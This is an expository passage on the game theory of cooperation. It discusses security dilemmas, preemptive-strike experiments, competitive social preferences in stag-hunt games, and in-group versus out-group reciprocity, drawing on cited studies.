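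In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis applied this idea to states. Weapons that one country buys for its own protection make its neighbour less safe. The neighbour arms in response, and the first country sees its fears confirmed. Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending, and when countries cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

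In Schelling's game of war and peace (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), the threshold of 2/3 depends on the balance between attack and defence. If a surprise attack would be devastating, so that S falls to −4, the threshold rises to 6/7. A peaceful country will then strike first if it sees just over a 14% chance that the other will attack. If strong defences raise S to 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/3.

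Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi (2013) studied preemptive attacks in *Preemptive Strike*. Two people each had some money and a button. Pressing the button cost the attacker a little, cost the victim much more, and prevented the victim from striking back. If neither pressed their button before time ran out, both kept all their money. In another version, only one person had a button.

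In the one-sided version, only one player has a button, so that player has no attack to fear. Pressing it loses him some money but loses the other player more, so someone who cares only about money should not press it, while someone who wants to come out ahead should. People attacked much more often when the other player could attack too, so in this experiment fear accounted for many attacks that a wish to win would not explain.

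### Players who want to win

A committed competitor cares only about his lead over the other player, so in Skyrms's game he defects whatever he expects the other player to do. The same holds in any game where T exceeds S, because defecting then improves his lead by T − S whichever choice the other player makes. This gain does not depend on R, so a larger stag would not change his choice.

Enough such players can make competing the better choice even for people who would prefer to cooperate. In Skyrms's game, where p* is 3/4, this happens if more than 25% of a population are committed competitors and people meet at random. A stag hunter will then find a partner less than 75% of the time, even if everyone else hunts stag.

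Milder rivalry also discourages cooperation. If a player subtracts only a fraction k of his partner's payoff from his own, his gain from cooperating with a cooperator shrinks from 1 to 1 − 4k, while his loss from cooperating with a defector stays at 3. The threshold becomes 3/(4 − 4k), which is 0.83 when k is 0.1 and reaches 1 when k is 0.25. When k is above 0.25, he defects even if he is certain that his partner will cooperate.

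The share of real people who are committed competitors depends on how researchers measure it. Liu and colleagues analysed the answers of 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. In one questionnaire, people choose among three ways to divide points with a hypothetical stranger, such as 480 each, 540 for themselves and 280 for the other, or 480 for themselves and 80 for the other. Someone who picks the last option over the second gives up 60 points to widen their lead from 260 to 400. Of the people this method could classify, 13.7% were competitors. On another measure, in which people choose a point on each of six scales, only 2.7% were.

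Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the scales, because only two of the six clearly separate competitors from people who want the most for themselves. They also accept that offering a competitive option in every question may encourage people to choose it. By the first method, the share ranged from 3.3% in Sweden to 31.0% in South Africa.

The table shows what such shares would mean in Skyrms's game if the people counted in them always defected. The last column is for a hunt that needs all ten members of a party.

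| Committed competitors | Cooperation needed from everyone else, in pairs | Chance that nine other hunters include no competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 77% | 78% |
| 13.7% | 87% | 27% |
| 25% | 100% | 8% |
| 31% | Not enough even at 100% | 4% |

When people hunt in pairs, cooperation is still possible at most of these shares of competitors. When a hunt needs all ten members of a party, a share of just over 3% makes it unprofitable. These figures assume that people cannot choose their partners or recognise competitors in advance.

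People's beliefs about the number of competitors can matter as much as the actual number. If 13.7% of people are competitors but everyone else believes the share is 30%, everyone will hunt hare, which will seem to confirm the belief. Such mistakes are plausible, since *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies of 2,615 people on a stable tendency to overestimate how strongly others believe that one person's gain is another's loss.

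Competitors also differ from doubters in how they respond to reassurance. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who cared about others and people who cared only about themselves came to cooperate with a partner who played tit for tat, but competitors did not. In Liu and colleagues' own data, competitors trusted other people least, as Kelley and Stahelski would expect.

Norms can encourage competition in people who do not personally value it. In *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* (Jin, Romano and colleagues, 2025), 3,371 people played a contest in which they could spend money to take an opponent's. Those who thought their society valued honour, including retaliation and a family's reputation, spent more and expected others to spend more. Participants' own attachment to these values did not predict how much they spent.

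These associations were weak, and the same perceived norms were also linked to more cooperation in a game where two people had to reach a joint target. The contest was also not an assurance game, because mutual restraint would not have been an equilibrium. If one player spent nothing, the other could take everything from him by spending a little.

The rules of a group can also give ordinary people a material reason to seek an advantage. In Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues' *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (2024), three players can each take a safe 60 or cooperate. With equal political power, each cooperator gets 110 if all three cooperate, 50 if two do, and 40 if only one does. After each round, the players spend money competing for power, which determines how cooperators divide the proceeds in the next round.

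With these payoffs, a player who holds less than about a tenth of the power earns more by defecting, even if the other two cooperate. Once he defects, neither of the others can earn 60 by continuing to cooperate. When players with more power got more from their spending in the contest, small leads could grow, and cooperation quickly broke down in the experiment. Power brought a larger share of the stag, so players had a reason to compete for it even if they didn't value winning for its own sake.

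### Reciprocity within and between groups

The same people may respond to cooperation generously in one relationship and grudgingly in another. Members of two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, responded in both ways in an experiment. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any fighting between them.

Two players each had five kina, about half a good day's wage. The first could send any part of this to the second, and the experimenter doubled the amount sent. The second stated in advance how much he would send back for each amount he might receive, and the experimenter doubled that too. The two would earn the most in total if both sent everything, but each would keep more by sending nothing.

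First movers sent more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second movers generally sent more back when they received more, whichever group their partner came from. But they tended to send back more than they had received if their partner was in their own group, and less if their partner was an outsider.

The players met only once, but if they kept responding in these ways, the two relationships would end at opposite extremes, even though both are reciprocal. An opening transfer of three kina would grow to four and then five if each person returned one more than he had just received, and would shrink to two, then one, then nothing if each returned one less.

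Simulations of how such habits might evolve gave a similar result. Repeated dealings within groups and competition between groups often sustained cooperation when combined, but neither did so reliably alone. With both present, the simulated people came to reciprocate generously with insiders and grudgingly with outsiders. The pattern could have arisen this way, but nobody knows how often early human groups competed or exchanged members.

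The second movers chose a return for every transfer they might receive, so doubt about the partner's choice cannot explain why they returned less to outsiders. They were not committed competitors either, since a committed competitor would have returned nothing. A first mover who expects a small return from an outsider has good reason to send little, so low expectations between groups can be accurate and also help keep cooperation low.
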